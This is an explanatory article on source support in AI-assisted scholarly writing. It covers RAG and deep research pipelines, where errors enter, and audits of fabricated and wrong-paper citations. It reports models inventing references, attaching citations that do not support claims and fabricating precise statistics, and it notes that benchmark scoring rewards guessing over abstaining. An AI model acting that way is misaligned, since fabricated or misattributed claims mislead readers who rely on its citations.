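# Source support, retrieval and fluent prose in AI-assisted scholarly writing

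## How does an AI writing tool connect a claim to a source?

AI writing tools for scholars draft literature reviews, related-work sections and sometimes whole papers. They are built on large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some tools polish or extend text that a scholar has begun. Others turn a research question into a referenced manuscript with almost no human help. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, puts the cost of such a paper at as little as $15.

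Scholarly writing includes references so that readers can check its claims. A claim is a statement that can be true or false and that a source could support or contradict. A source supports a claim when a careful reader would accept the claim based on that source. AI tools produce references in three ways. A model can write them from memory, or it can write from passages that a search has retrieved. It can also work as a deep research agent, which plans many searches and goes through the results before it writes a long report.

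### Why fluent text need not be true

Training pushes a model to give high probability to the words that come next in real documents. Grammar, spelling and the stock phrases of academic prose recur in millions of documents, and models rarely get them wrong. Some facts also recur often enough for models to get them right. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, gives the example of the year 1776 at the end of a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence. When the training text does not settle the next word, the model still produces one that reads just as fluently.

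Bibliographic details are an especially bad case, because no rule leads from a topic to the surname, title and year of a paper about it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) classes references among the arbitrary facts and concludes that a model which predicts text well should invent some of them, even under ideal conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave the argument a more general form:

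error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here V is the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible but false ones. The misclassification rate is how often someone would be wrong if they used the model's probabilities to sort an equal mix of valid strings and errors. The term δ measures how far those probabilities depart from the training text, and it is small after ordinary training. Spelling is easy to sort, so the lower bound on the error rate is close to zero. Birthdays are hard to sort, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the newly trained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A reference has far more possible wrong versions than a birthday.

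In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chat models that had no web search for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different, believable title, and all three were wrong.

The bound applies to models that have had only their initial training, and a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never err. Further training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. But most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so a model that guesses will outscore one that abstains, and developers tune their models to score well. A tool that cites from memory has the same problem, most visibly when it produces references to works that do not exist.

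### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

Most current work uses outside documents. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on systems that link text to evidence. They counted 126 approaches that use external sources and 25 that rely on what the model learned in training. The most common design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes from passages selected by a search.

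The system first turns the question into a query and searches a collection of documents with it. If the collection lacks the answer, no later step can supply it. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024), which draws on case studies, lists missing content as the first failure point and warns that the system may still answer confidently when the question is close to the collection's subject. The search can also miss relevant documents that use different wording. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) recount how The AI Scientist, an automated research system, presented a standard training technique as new because its keyword search had not matched the different names that researchers use for it.

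Many systems then convert the query and every passage into vectors, long lists of numbers that encode subject matter, and rank the passages by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the vectors' directions match. Rasheed and colleagues point out that a paper showing that X relieves Y, a paper refuting it and a paper on some unrelated mechanism all score high because they all mention X and Y. Similarity is also symmetric, so it can't capture the direction of support, which runs from evidence to claim. They regard this mismatch as a mathematical one that larger models will not fix. That seems right for similarity scores alone but too strong for whole systems, since many of them have a language model review the top results and discard some before drafting starts.

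The system then passes the few highest-ranked passages to the writing model. *RankRAG* (2024) notes that a longer list includes more of the relevant material but also more irrelevant text, which makes the answer worse. It cites an optimum of around ten passages for questions about long documents. With a limit of ten, a decisive passage ranked fifteenth would not reach the writing model.

When an AI tool drafts from retrieved passages, those passages can be on topic and still not contain the answer. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026), researchers told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" whenever the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of 300 such cases. They also refused up to 29.7% of the questions that the documents did answer. These models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, but *Sufficient Context* (2024)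 had already found that larger models invented answers in many cases where the passages were insufficient, and abstained less with RAG than without it. Relevant-looking text apparently makes a model more likely to answer, even when the text doesn't support an answer.

The last step is attaching the citation, which Schreieder and colleagues note is not part of standard RAG, so developers have to add it. They can have the model mark the passage it is using as it writes, or they can search for a source that fits a finished sentence. The second method risks post-rationalization, which means citing a passage that was not the basis of the claim. Citations also vary in precision. Of the studies in the review, 43% cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs and only 12% cite single sentences, so even when a reference is correct, the reader may have to search a long document for the supporting passage.

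### Deep research agents

A plain RAG system runs this sequence in a fixed order, usually once. A deep research agent repeats it and adjusts as it goes. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, a survey of such systems, divide the work into four components:

- query planning, which breaks the question into smaller ones;
- information acquisition, the searching and filtering;
- memory management, which keeps, updates or drops findings along the way;
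- answer generation, which turns the findings into a report with citations.

The gain over plain RAG comes from feedback. One system in the survey checks whether the documents it has retrieved support an answer and, if they do not, writes a new query for the missing information.

The loop introduces new errors. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that stop before they have all the evidence, often on tasks that require an exhaustive search. When sources conflict in longer research tasks, agents may rely on those that appeared early or prominently, without cross-checking.

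Citations also pass through more steps. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) presents a system in which every piece of extracted evidence carries an identifier, computed from its web address, throughout the process. The identifier keeps the evidence linked to its address but cannot ensure that the wording stays faithful to the page.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured how often errors enter between source and report in three leading open-source systems. Each system splits the job among several language-model agents: searchers condense pages, researchers write notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. From runs on 20 research questions, they sampled sentences and checked each against the input of the agent that wrote it. In Nvidia's AI-Q, extracts from single documents had mistakes 3.8% of the time, compared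 with 62.0% for summaries across all the documents that a query returned and 70.8% for the researcher agents' notes. Combining sources appears to be the step most prone to error, although the rate for notes may also reflect AI-Q's use of a weaker model for note-writing than for the orchestrator.

The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's finished reports. About 30% of its errors were statements that its input did not fully support. The rest were citation faults, in which the sentence matched the material but its source had been dropped, was incomplete or had never been there. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator the single-document extracts instead of the notes, the share of fully supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, while the score for report quality barely changed. The standard errors were about four points, so the gain in support could be partly noise.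 A language model assigned the labels, which matched human labels on 76% of a 50-sentence sample.

### What a reliable claim needs

Each of these faults breaks a different part of the link between claim and source. For a reader to rely on a claim in an AI-written review, five conditions have to hold:

1. The source exists.
2. The search found the relevant sources, including those that disagree.
3. The cited source supports the sentence. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used a handy test: put "According to the cited pages" in front of the sentence and ask whether an ordinary reader would agree.
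4. The sentence is no stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows.
5. A reader can find the passage.

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of automated research systems, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) separate factuality (whether a claim is true) from attribution (whether the cited evidence supports it). A true sentence can cite a source that doesn't support it. A sentence can also match its source exactly and still mislead if five other studies found the opposite. Ding and colleagues worry most about a confident synthesis that merges several papers into a claim that none of them makes. A quick check misses this error because every reference in the sentence is real and on topic.

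Rasheed and colleagues count research output as auditable only if an independent reviewer can verify a claim with far less effort than it took to produce. Most readers will not check a reference if doing so takes an afternoon.

### Four measures and a worked example

Researchers quantify parts of this list. For example, a ten-sentence paragraph might have 12 citations. The search behind it might have returned 16 papers, and 20 papers in the literature might have been relevant to the question.

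| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval recall | Share of the relevant papers that the search found | 8 of 20, or 40% |
| Retrieval precision | Share of the found papers that are relevant | 8 of 16, or 50% |
| Citation precision | Share of citations whose source supports at least one claim in their sentence | 9 of 12, or 75% |
| Claim coverage | Share of sentences whose cited sources support all their claims | 6 of 10, or 60% |

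The definitions of the last two come from Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScholar-Bench*, a test in which AI systems write the related-work sections of recent papers. Published figures need some care because terms and scoring rules vary. Many papers, including Hirsch and colleagues', call claim coverage "citation recall". When Patel and colleagues score claim coverage, they also accept sources cited in a neighbouring sentence, which raises the result. Liu and colleagues use a stricter rule for citation precision. A source that supports only part of a sentence counts only if the sentence's sources together support all of it and none does so alone. Applying this rule to the example would lower citation precision from 75% to 58% if two of the nine good citations backed half a sentence whose other half had no source.

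Retrieval recall is the hardest to measure because someone must first decide which 20 papers matter. Patel and colleagues use the important references in the human-written section as a proxy for those papers. A language model selects these references, and its selections matched human experts' judgments for 65.9% of them.

If an editor then improves the paragraph's style sentence by sentence, leaving every claim and citation in place, all four measures stay the same because none of them depends on style. The search still returned the same 16 papers, and the same eight are relevant. Nine of the 12 citations still support something in their sentence, and six sentences still have full support. Merging sentences can change the figures. For example, joining a fully supported sentence to an unsupported one lowers coverage from 6 of 10 to 5 of 9, but only because coverage is counted by sentence.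 Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" is more than a style edit because it changes the claim.

Real systems show the same separation. In Patel and colleagues' test, OpenAI's DeepResearch scored .857 for organization, meaning that a language-model judge usually preferred its text to the human-written section, but it scored only .138 for claim coverage. A search agent built on Claude, Anthropic's model, scored lower for organization (.698) but higher for claim coverage (.760). Both systems date from 2025. Among the 2026 systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested, TrajectoryKit came close to a rival on report quality, but only 7.1% of its sentences had adequate sources. Typically, it invented a precise statistic and cited a page that did not contain it.

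None of the four measures captures the fourth condition, which concerns the strength of the claim. In the example, the search missed 12 of the 20 relevant papers. Even if those 12 contradicted the six fully supported sentences, claim coverage would still be 60%.

### The thesis and what would count against it

Kong and colleagues write of AI literature review that "the binding constraint is not fluency but faithfulness", meaning whether each claim is linked to a source that supports it. Ding and colleagues report that developers of automated surveys have largely conceded that "fluent prose is the easy part" and that checking each statement against its evidence is harder. Both are judgements based on reading a large literature, and neither survey ran an experiment comparing fluency with source support.

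This thesis also differs from the stronger view that better retrieval would improve a review more than better writing would. Kong and colleagues call retrieval the foundation of everything that follows, but they also observe that finding relevant papers is getting easier while using them faithfully remains difficult. For example, a system could find all 20 relevant papers and still misreport half of them.

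The thesis about faithful citation would be doubtful if improving the prose without changing the claims or sources made readers' beliefs markedly more accurate, or if experts mostly rejected AI-written reviews for being unreadable. A harder test of the stronger view about retrieval is to give a system the right sources and see what still goes wrong. Patel and colleagues did this, and even their best system covered only about 53% of the key facts in the human-written sections.

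*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also seems to count against the retrieval view. In the agent runs it analyzed, retrieval steps were frequent but carried relatively little risk, while decision-making and the final write-up had much higher error rates. Another of its findings weakens this objection. Errors about which candidates to consider at all were concentrated in retrieval, and although they were among the rarer errors, a run that contained one was more likely to fail.

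Part of the disagreement is over where retrieval ends and drafting begins. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) defines retrieval broadly, counting failures to integrate and verify information as retrieval failures. If retrieval means only searching a collection and selecting what to write from, a sentence that distorts a well-chosen passage is a drafting failure, even if it is well written.

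## How many cited works do not exist?

A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. Two studies each searched about 2.5 million papers for fabricated references and reached very different totals. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 146,932 appeared in four large archives in 2025 alone. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,046 in just over three years of biomedical papers. Both studies found a sharp rise from mid-2024, and most of the gap between their totals seems to come from how they counted.

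### Why a model invents references

A reference lists a paper's authors, title, venue, year and often its DOI (a permanent identifier). A model writing a reference from memory fills in any details it has not memorized with probable guesses. The title may then come from one paper and the authors from another, or either may be made up.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine open models for lists of 5, 10 or 15 references on 50 computer science topics, without letting them search. They checked the 108,000 references against OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, and used web searches for doubtful cases. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, got 10.5% of references entirely right in lists of five and 8.0% in lists of 15. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then fell sharply, so longer lists contain a larger share of errors.

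Author names were wrong most often. In Qwen2.5-32B's lists of 15 references, 40.2% of the titles were correct but only 13.1% of the author fields were, so at least 27% of its references combined a correct title with wrong authors. The models tested were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and these figures do not indicate the error rates of today's leading models.

Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on Qwen2.5-32B's internal activity. Within a single field, these classifiers distinguished correct entries from false ones fairly well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on one field was close to chance on the others. The model's activity while writing therefore contains some information about whether an entry is false, but it seems to contain no general signal that developers could use to detect invented entries across fields.

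Leading models differ widely in how often they decline to answer when they lack a fact. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall in subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at their maximum effort settings, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

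These percentages are shares of the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly, so its 11% rate amounts to fewer than five wrong answers per 100 questions. A rate of 50% shows that some of the strongest models still guess about half the time when they don't have the answer. It does not mean that half of their references are false, because the test covers facts, not references.

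### An estimate across four archives

Real references often fail to match a database too. A title may contain a typo, or the cited work may be a report that no catalogue lists. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the overall rate of fabrication instead of classifying each reference. They measured the share of references whose titles they could not find, used the rate before language models became widespread as a baseline, and counted only the later increase above it as fabricated.

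Their 111 million references came from papers dated 2020 to 2025 in four archives:

- arXiv, which hosts preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science;
- bioRxiv, for biology preprints;
- SSRN, for working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities;
- a 10% sample of PubMed Central, which holds peer-reviewed biomedical papers.

Zhao and colleagues searched two catalogues by title and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove entries that were not academic works and repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They searched Google Scholar for those before declaring them missing.

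The unmatched share was stable until late 2022 and climbed most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references in arXiv, 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN. This amounts to about 12,700 fabricated references in one month, including 8,140 in PubMed Central. The PubMed Central figure was apparently scaled up from the sample to the whole archive. The annual total of 146,932 assumes the trend continued from September to December.

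Social science and computer science had markedly higher rates than other fields. Zhao and colleagues also used the wording of arXiv abstracts to estimate how much authors had used language models. Subfields with more AI-like writing had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.441), as did individual papers with more AI-like writing.

Few of the papers had mostly invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors accept a mixture of real and invented suggestions without checking them all. Such a mixture is worse for readers than an obvious fake, because spot-checking a few references will usually turn up real ones.

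Solo authors and small teams had the highest rates of fabricated citations. Last authors on affected papers had 62.1% fewer earlier publications on arXiv, and 73.2% fewer on SSRN, than last authors on similar papers. By 2025 this gap in output had largely closed, so the researchers most likely to cite fabricated works were also producing papers much faster than before.

Existing checks stopped only a minority of fabricated references. By August 2025, the rate of fabricated references among 30,981 manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators was 4.5 times the rate among accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references passed moderation, which is not designed to audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. The most influential tenth of biomedical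 journals had a lower rate and the least influential tenth a higher one, with no clear trend in between.

### Invented and borrowed authors

Fabricated references can name people who do not exist or credit real researchers with papers they never wrote. On arXiv, Zhao and colleagues found that names in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely than names in real ones to match any known researcher. The names that did match belonged to people with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to be men's names.

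The real references in the same papers were also skewed towards prominent authors. If AI tools suggested many of those, their effect on who gets cited extends well beyond fabricated references.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, describes a reference that had a real title and the correct venue but listed none of the real authors. The people it named instead were all prominent in the field. Zhao and colleagues' method matches only titles, so it would count this reference as real. If the pattern in Chen and colleagues' experiment holds for published papers, such cases could be common.

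Models also tend to reuse the same names when they invent people. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked several models to make up experts. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, produced "Elena Vasquez" in about two-thirds of 30 requests, and when asked for a pair, it often named "Marcus Chen" as her colleague. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced "Aris Thorne" in 93% of requests. Newer Claude models used the Vasquez name much less.

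Brzozowski and Chung then looked for such names in scholarly databases. On Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, they found 1,655 records attributed to two journals with no publisher record. The claimed publication dates ran from 2020 to 2023, but 99% of the DOIs dated from March and April 2026. Although they had searched only by journal name, the most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers.

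Anyone with a free account can create a DOI on Zenodo, as Maiberg (2026) notes in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*. A reference to one of these records would pass a check that tests only whether its DOI works. By May 2026 the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of them, and Brzozowski and Chung saw no sign that real papers had begun to cite them. A name alone is weak evidence, since there are real people called Elena Vasquez.

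### A count in biomedical papers

Topaz and colleagues looked for individual fabricated references in the open-access part of PubMed Central from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. Of the 125.6 million references it contained, they checked the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier. Their program compared the details in each reference with the PubMed record filed under that identifier. Filters, which relied partly on a language model, removed mismatches caused by formatting slips. The program then searched four databases, including Google Scholar, for the remaining references and classed a reference as fabricated only if none of them contained it.

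This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked 500 entries without knowing how the program had classified them and put its precision at 91%, so about 3,700 of the 4,046 should be fabricated. The check did not measure how many fabricated references the program missed. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at the evidence-review organization Cochrane, called the findings serious but said the letter left out considerable detail about its methods.

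CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports a higher rate of fake references in review articles than in other papers, at 16.7 per 10,000 papers against 10.6. Reviews tend to cite more works and the rate is per paper, so longer reference lists may explain part of the difference. The higher rate is still a problem for readers who rely on reviews to summarize the evidence.

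About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but in a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists. Other articles and some systematic reviews have already cited some of the fabricated references, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

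Smaller audits in computing found similar results. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) identified nearly 300 papers with at least one fabricated reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* reports three manually confirmed cases in the 2025 proceedings of the main computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

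### Why the two totals differ

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and a 10% sample of PubMed Central | Open-access part of PubMed Central |
| Period | 2020 to August 2025 | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| References checked | 111 million | 97.1 million, all with a PubMed identifier |
| What they counted | Estimated excess of unmatched titles over the earlier rate | Individual references missing from four databases |
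| Total | 146,932 in 2025 | 4,046 in the whole period |

The wider range of archives explains only part of the gap. For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 is twice what Topaz and colleagues found in three years. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references in an average paper, that is one reference in 7,700. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27%, or one in 370, is about 20 times as high.

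The PubMed identifier is probably the main reason. A work that does not exist has no identifier, so a fabricated reference could enter Topaz and colleagues' audit only if it carried another paper's identifier. Fabricated references without one were among the 23% of references that the audit left out. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article suspected that publishers' software attaches the wrong identifiers through faulty matching. The same commenter described a 2025 materials-science paper, outside the audit's scope, with nine apparently invented references whose DOIs did not resolve.

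Zhao and colleagues' method could overcount fabricated citations if titles became harder to find after 2022 for another reason, such as more citations of works too new for the databases. They report that sensitivity tests gave consistent results. The method could also undercount, because it accepts a title as real when Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it. It can therefore miss fabricated titles that other authors have copied, which are becoming more common.

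The smaller total is best read as a minimum for biomedicine. The larger total better indicates the scale of the problem, but it cannot be used to identify which references are false.

### Cause and importance

Neither audit can show that AI produced a given reference, as Badalova and Mayr (2026) point out in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. Topaz and colleagues list careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell manuscripts, as possible causes. In one surgical journal, for example, the same two authors appeared on 11 papers that together contained 15 fabricated references. The timing of the rise and its link with AI-like wording make language models the most likely main cause overall, but this evidence is about millions of papers and can't establish what any one author did.

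The audits also do not record which tools the authors used, and published papers alone cannot show whether fabricated references came from tools with or without retrieval. Zhao and colleagues note that fabricated references kept increasing while retrieval-augmented systems improved. They suggest that the rise from mid-2024 may reflect new AI search tools and research assistants that took over finding citations. That would be evidence against the idea that retrieval solves the problem. But a tool that copies its references from retrieved records does not have to generate titles, and many authors may still have been using models without retrieval.

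The totals also do not measure how much each fabrication matters. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that Topaz and colleagues' analysis was "simplistic" because it did not separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from incidental ones. He said the "bigger and more important problem" was AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly invented. Zhao and colleagues likewise say that citing real works for claims that do not appear in them is more prevalent and harder to detect than fabrication. Neither audit counted such citations, but even in SSRN, the worst of the four archives, the estimate implies that about 98% of references pointed to works that exist.

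## When the cited work exists, does it support the sentence?

Audits of fabricated references test only whether the cited works exist, which a program can usually check by looking them up. Checking whether a work supports the claim requires a second audit, which involves reading both. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, observes that the citations in AI answers often establish only whether a source exists.

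### Two audits of the same citations

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) carried out both audits on one set of citations. Its 12,553 biomedical questions, such as whether therapies aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease, have no agreed answers, so a model cannot do well by reproducing an expected source. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered questions from the collection with access to databases such as PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov.

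Their answers cited 4,863 identifiers, and only about 35 (0.7%) matched no record. Jeong's first count of missing records was more than ten times too high because it included temporary lookup failures.

For the second audit, a language model compared the title and abstract of each cited work with the claim beside the citation. Of 4,649 real citations, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not support it. Jeong calls this last group wrong-paper citations. In one case, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine had remained about 91% effective and cited an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the answer named the correct trial, but the identifier was for the wrong paper.

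| Model | Identifiers that exist | Real citations judged | Support the claim | Support it in part | Wrong paper (first judge) | Wrong paper (second judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 99.8% | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 99.6% | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.7% | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.3% | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

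DeepSeek-V4 supplied 72% of the citations, so the pooled figures mostly reflect that model. Weighting the three models equally would raise the wrong-paper rate to 30.0%, but GLM-5.1's rate is based on only 97 citations.

The high existence rate doesn't show that the identifiers are correct, because PubMed numbers its records more or less in sequence and a misremembered number usually belongs to some other real article. Trial registries leave much more of their number range unused, so a wrong number there usually matches no trial. This may be why most of the identifiers that GLM-5.1 invented were trial numbers.

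*Med-V1* (2026) found a similar contrast in medical answers by GPT-4o and GPT-5. Most of the DOIs the models produced were invalid, which a simple lookup would reveal. When the models had to cite PubMed identifiers directly, apparently from memory, 96.3% of GPT-4o's citations and 85.7% of GPT-5's failed on content.

### How far the judges agree

The first judge in Jeong's audit was GLM-5.1, one of the three models under test. It gave its own citations the worst marks, so it did not favour its own citations over the others. Jeong then had Claude Opus 4.7, a model from a different developer, judge the whole set again. Claude put the wrong-paper rate at 10.6% and ranked the three models in the same order. On a sample of 118 citations, the two judges had a Cohen's kappa of 0.755, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

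Reading only abstracts does not seem to have inflated the rate of unsupported citations. When a judge read the full text of 149 cited works, 16.1% still failed to support the claim. The large group of partly supporting citations is a bigger source of uncertainty. In a small probe of 25 of them, ten gave no support under a stricter test, for example because the study covered the wrong population.

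Agreement with a human reader was weaker. One person without medical training labelled 50 citations, a sample weighted towards doubtful cases, and marked six as wrong-paper. Claude Opus 4.7 marked 11 of the same 50, and GLM-5.1 marked 18. Each model marked five of the reader's six, so both agreed with the reader on blatant errors but not on borderline ones. The models may have been too strict, or the reader may have accepted papers that were on topic but did not establish the specific claim. Jeong leaves the question to medical experts, who have not yet checked the sample.

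Automatic judges can also be too lenient. *InsightRAG* (2026) includes a small audit of citations in AI-written surveys. The automatic judge agreed with human readers on 20 of 24 cases and was more lenient on the other four. Differences of a few percentage points between studies that use different judges therefore mean little.

### Wrong citations in good answers

Readers may not be able to spot bad citations by the quality of the answer around them. Jeong examined 879 answers graded for grounding, meaning whether they backed a key claim with real cited evidence, and found no detectable association between that grade and the presence of a wrong-paper citation. The risk ratio was 1.07 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.31), where 1 means no association. A modest link is still possible, and the comparison covers whole answers, not single claims.

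Answers usually cite several works. Of the well-grounded answers that contained a wrong-paper citation, 73% also contained a citation that supported its claim. A reader who finds that one reference supports its claim has therefore learned little about the others.

Benchmarks can have the same fault. A language model wrote the sample answers in OpenBioRQ. Nearly all of their PubMed identifiers exist, but about 74% point to works that do not support the claim, and a second judge found almost the same rate. Jeong therefore did not use these citations for grading. If a benchmark treated them as the correct sources, models would score higher for repeating its mistakes.

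### Medical answers from older chat models

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) audited seven models on 800 medical questions. Their program, SourceCheckup, produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), which covers an earlier version of the study, describes how the program works. SourceCheckup takes its questions from Mayo Clinic pages, a reference work for doctors and a Reddit forum, splits each answer into single statements, and has GPT-4 compare every statement with the sources given in the answer.

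Under this method, a statement counts as supported if any source cited in the answer supports it, even if the citation is in the wrong place. GPT-4's verdicts matched the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians matched one another.

Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and some contradicted those sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. If unsupported statements were spread randomly, only about one in six answers with five statements would contain none. More than half of GPT-4o's answers contained none, so the unsupported statements seem to cluster in particular answers.

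In the earlier version of the study, GPT-4 with search did worst on questions from Reddit, where only 30% of its answers had full support. These questions often lack a clear answer and draw on several fields of medicine.

Stanford HAI also describes two errors by GPT-4 with search. In one, it generated the claim that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, which is the opposite of its source's conclusion. In the other, it gave 360 joules as the recommended starting dose for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction, and cited a source that discussed only biphasic devices. That dose could be correct, but a reader could not confirm it from the source.

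In that earlier version, four of the five models often produced web addresses that did not work. The fifth, GPT-4 with search, did not have this problem, but up to 30% of its statements still had no support.

### Newer systems

The models in both versions of that study are now old, but later audits have found the same gap. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models as deep research agents on 130 questions. A program extracted each citation and fetched the page. A language-model judge then decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The results for six of the models were:

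| Model | Links that work | Relevant pages | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer versions were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2 on factual support, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Claude Opus 4.5. All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

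The scoring is strict in two ways. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every preceding sentence that has none, even those it may not have been meant to cover. Uncertain judgments also receive no credit. True support rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than the table shows, but the scoring rules alone seem unlikely to explain the 46-point gap between relevance and support for GPT-5.4.

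An unsupported citation does not always mean the model made something up. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could back clinical claims with word-for-word quotes from reference material. Claude Opus 5's quotes fully established only 37.1% of its claims. When a language-model judge searched the sections Claude had read for the missing evidence, the supported share rose to 85.1%. Three OpenAI models reached more than 92.5% on the same measure.

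For many claims, then, the model had the supporting evidence available but failed to attach the right quotes. This doesn't show whether the model actually used that evidence. Missing quotes and invented claims both serve the reader badly, but a missing quote can be fixed with a better link, while an invented claim has to be removed.

### Where the errors enter

Hirsch and colleagues also traced sentences in the final report that their cited sources did not support back through AI-Q's agents to their origin. A language model compared each sentence with the material that the orchestrator had received. If the sentence went beyond that material or had lost a citation, they attributed the error to the orchestrator. If it matched, the program repeated the test for the agent that had supplied the matching passage.

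AI-Q's errors were mostly citation faults by the orchestrator. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator introduced 52.6% of the errors and the agent that drafts the chapters introduced the rest. Only 28.5% of MS-Agent's sentences had adequate sources, partly because its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers cannot open. In TrajectoryKit, every traced error began with the orchestrator, and 95% were statements that its material did not support.

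A low score for claim coverage can reflect lost labels in one system and invented facts in another. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the strength of the underlying model matters more than the division of labour. TrajectoryKit used one small model for every role, while the other two systems gave the orchestrator a much stronger one. The researchers did not swap models within a system to test this idea.

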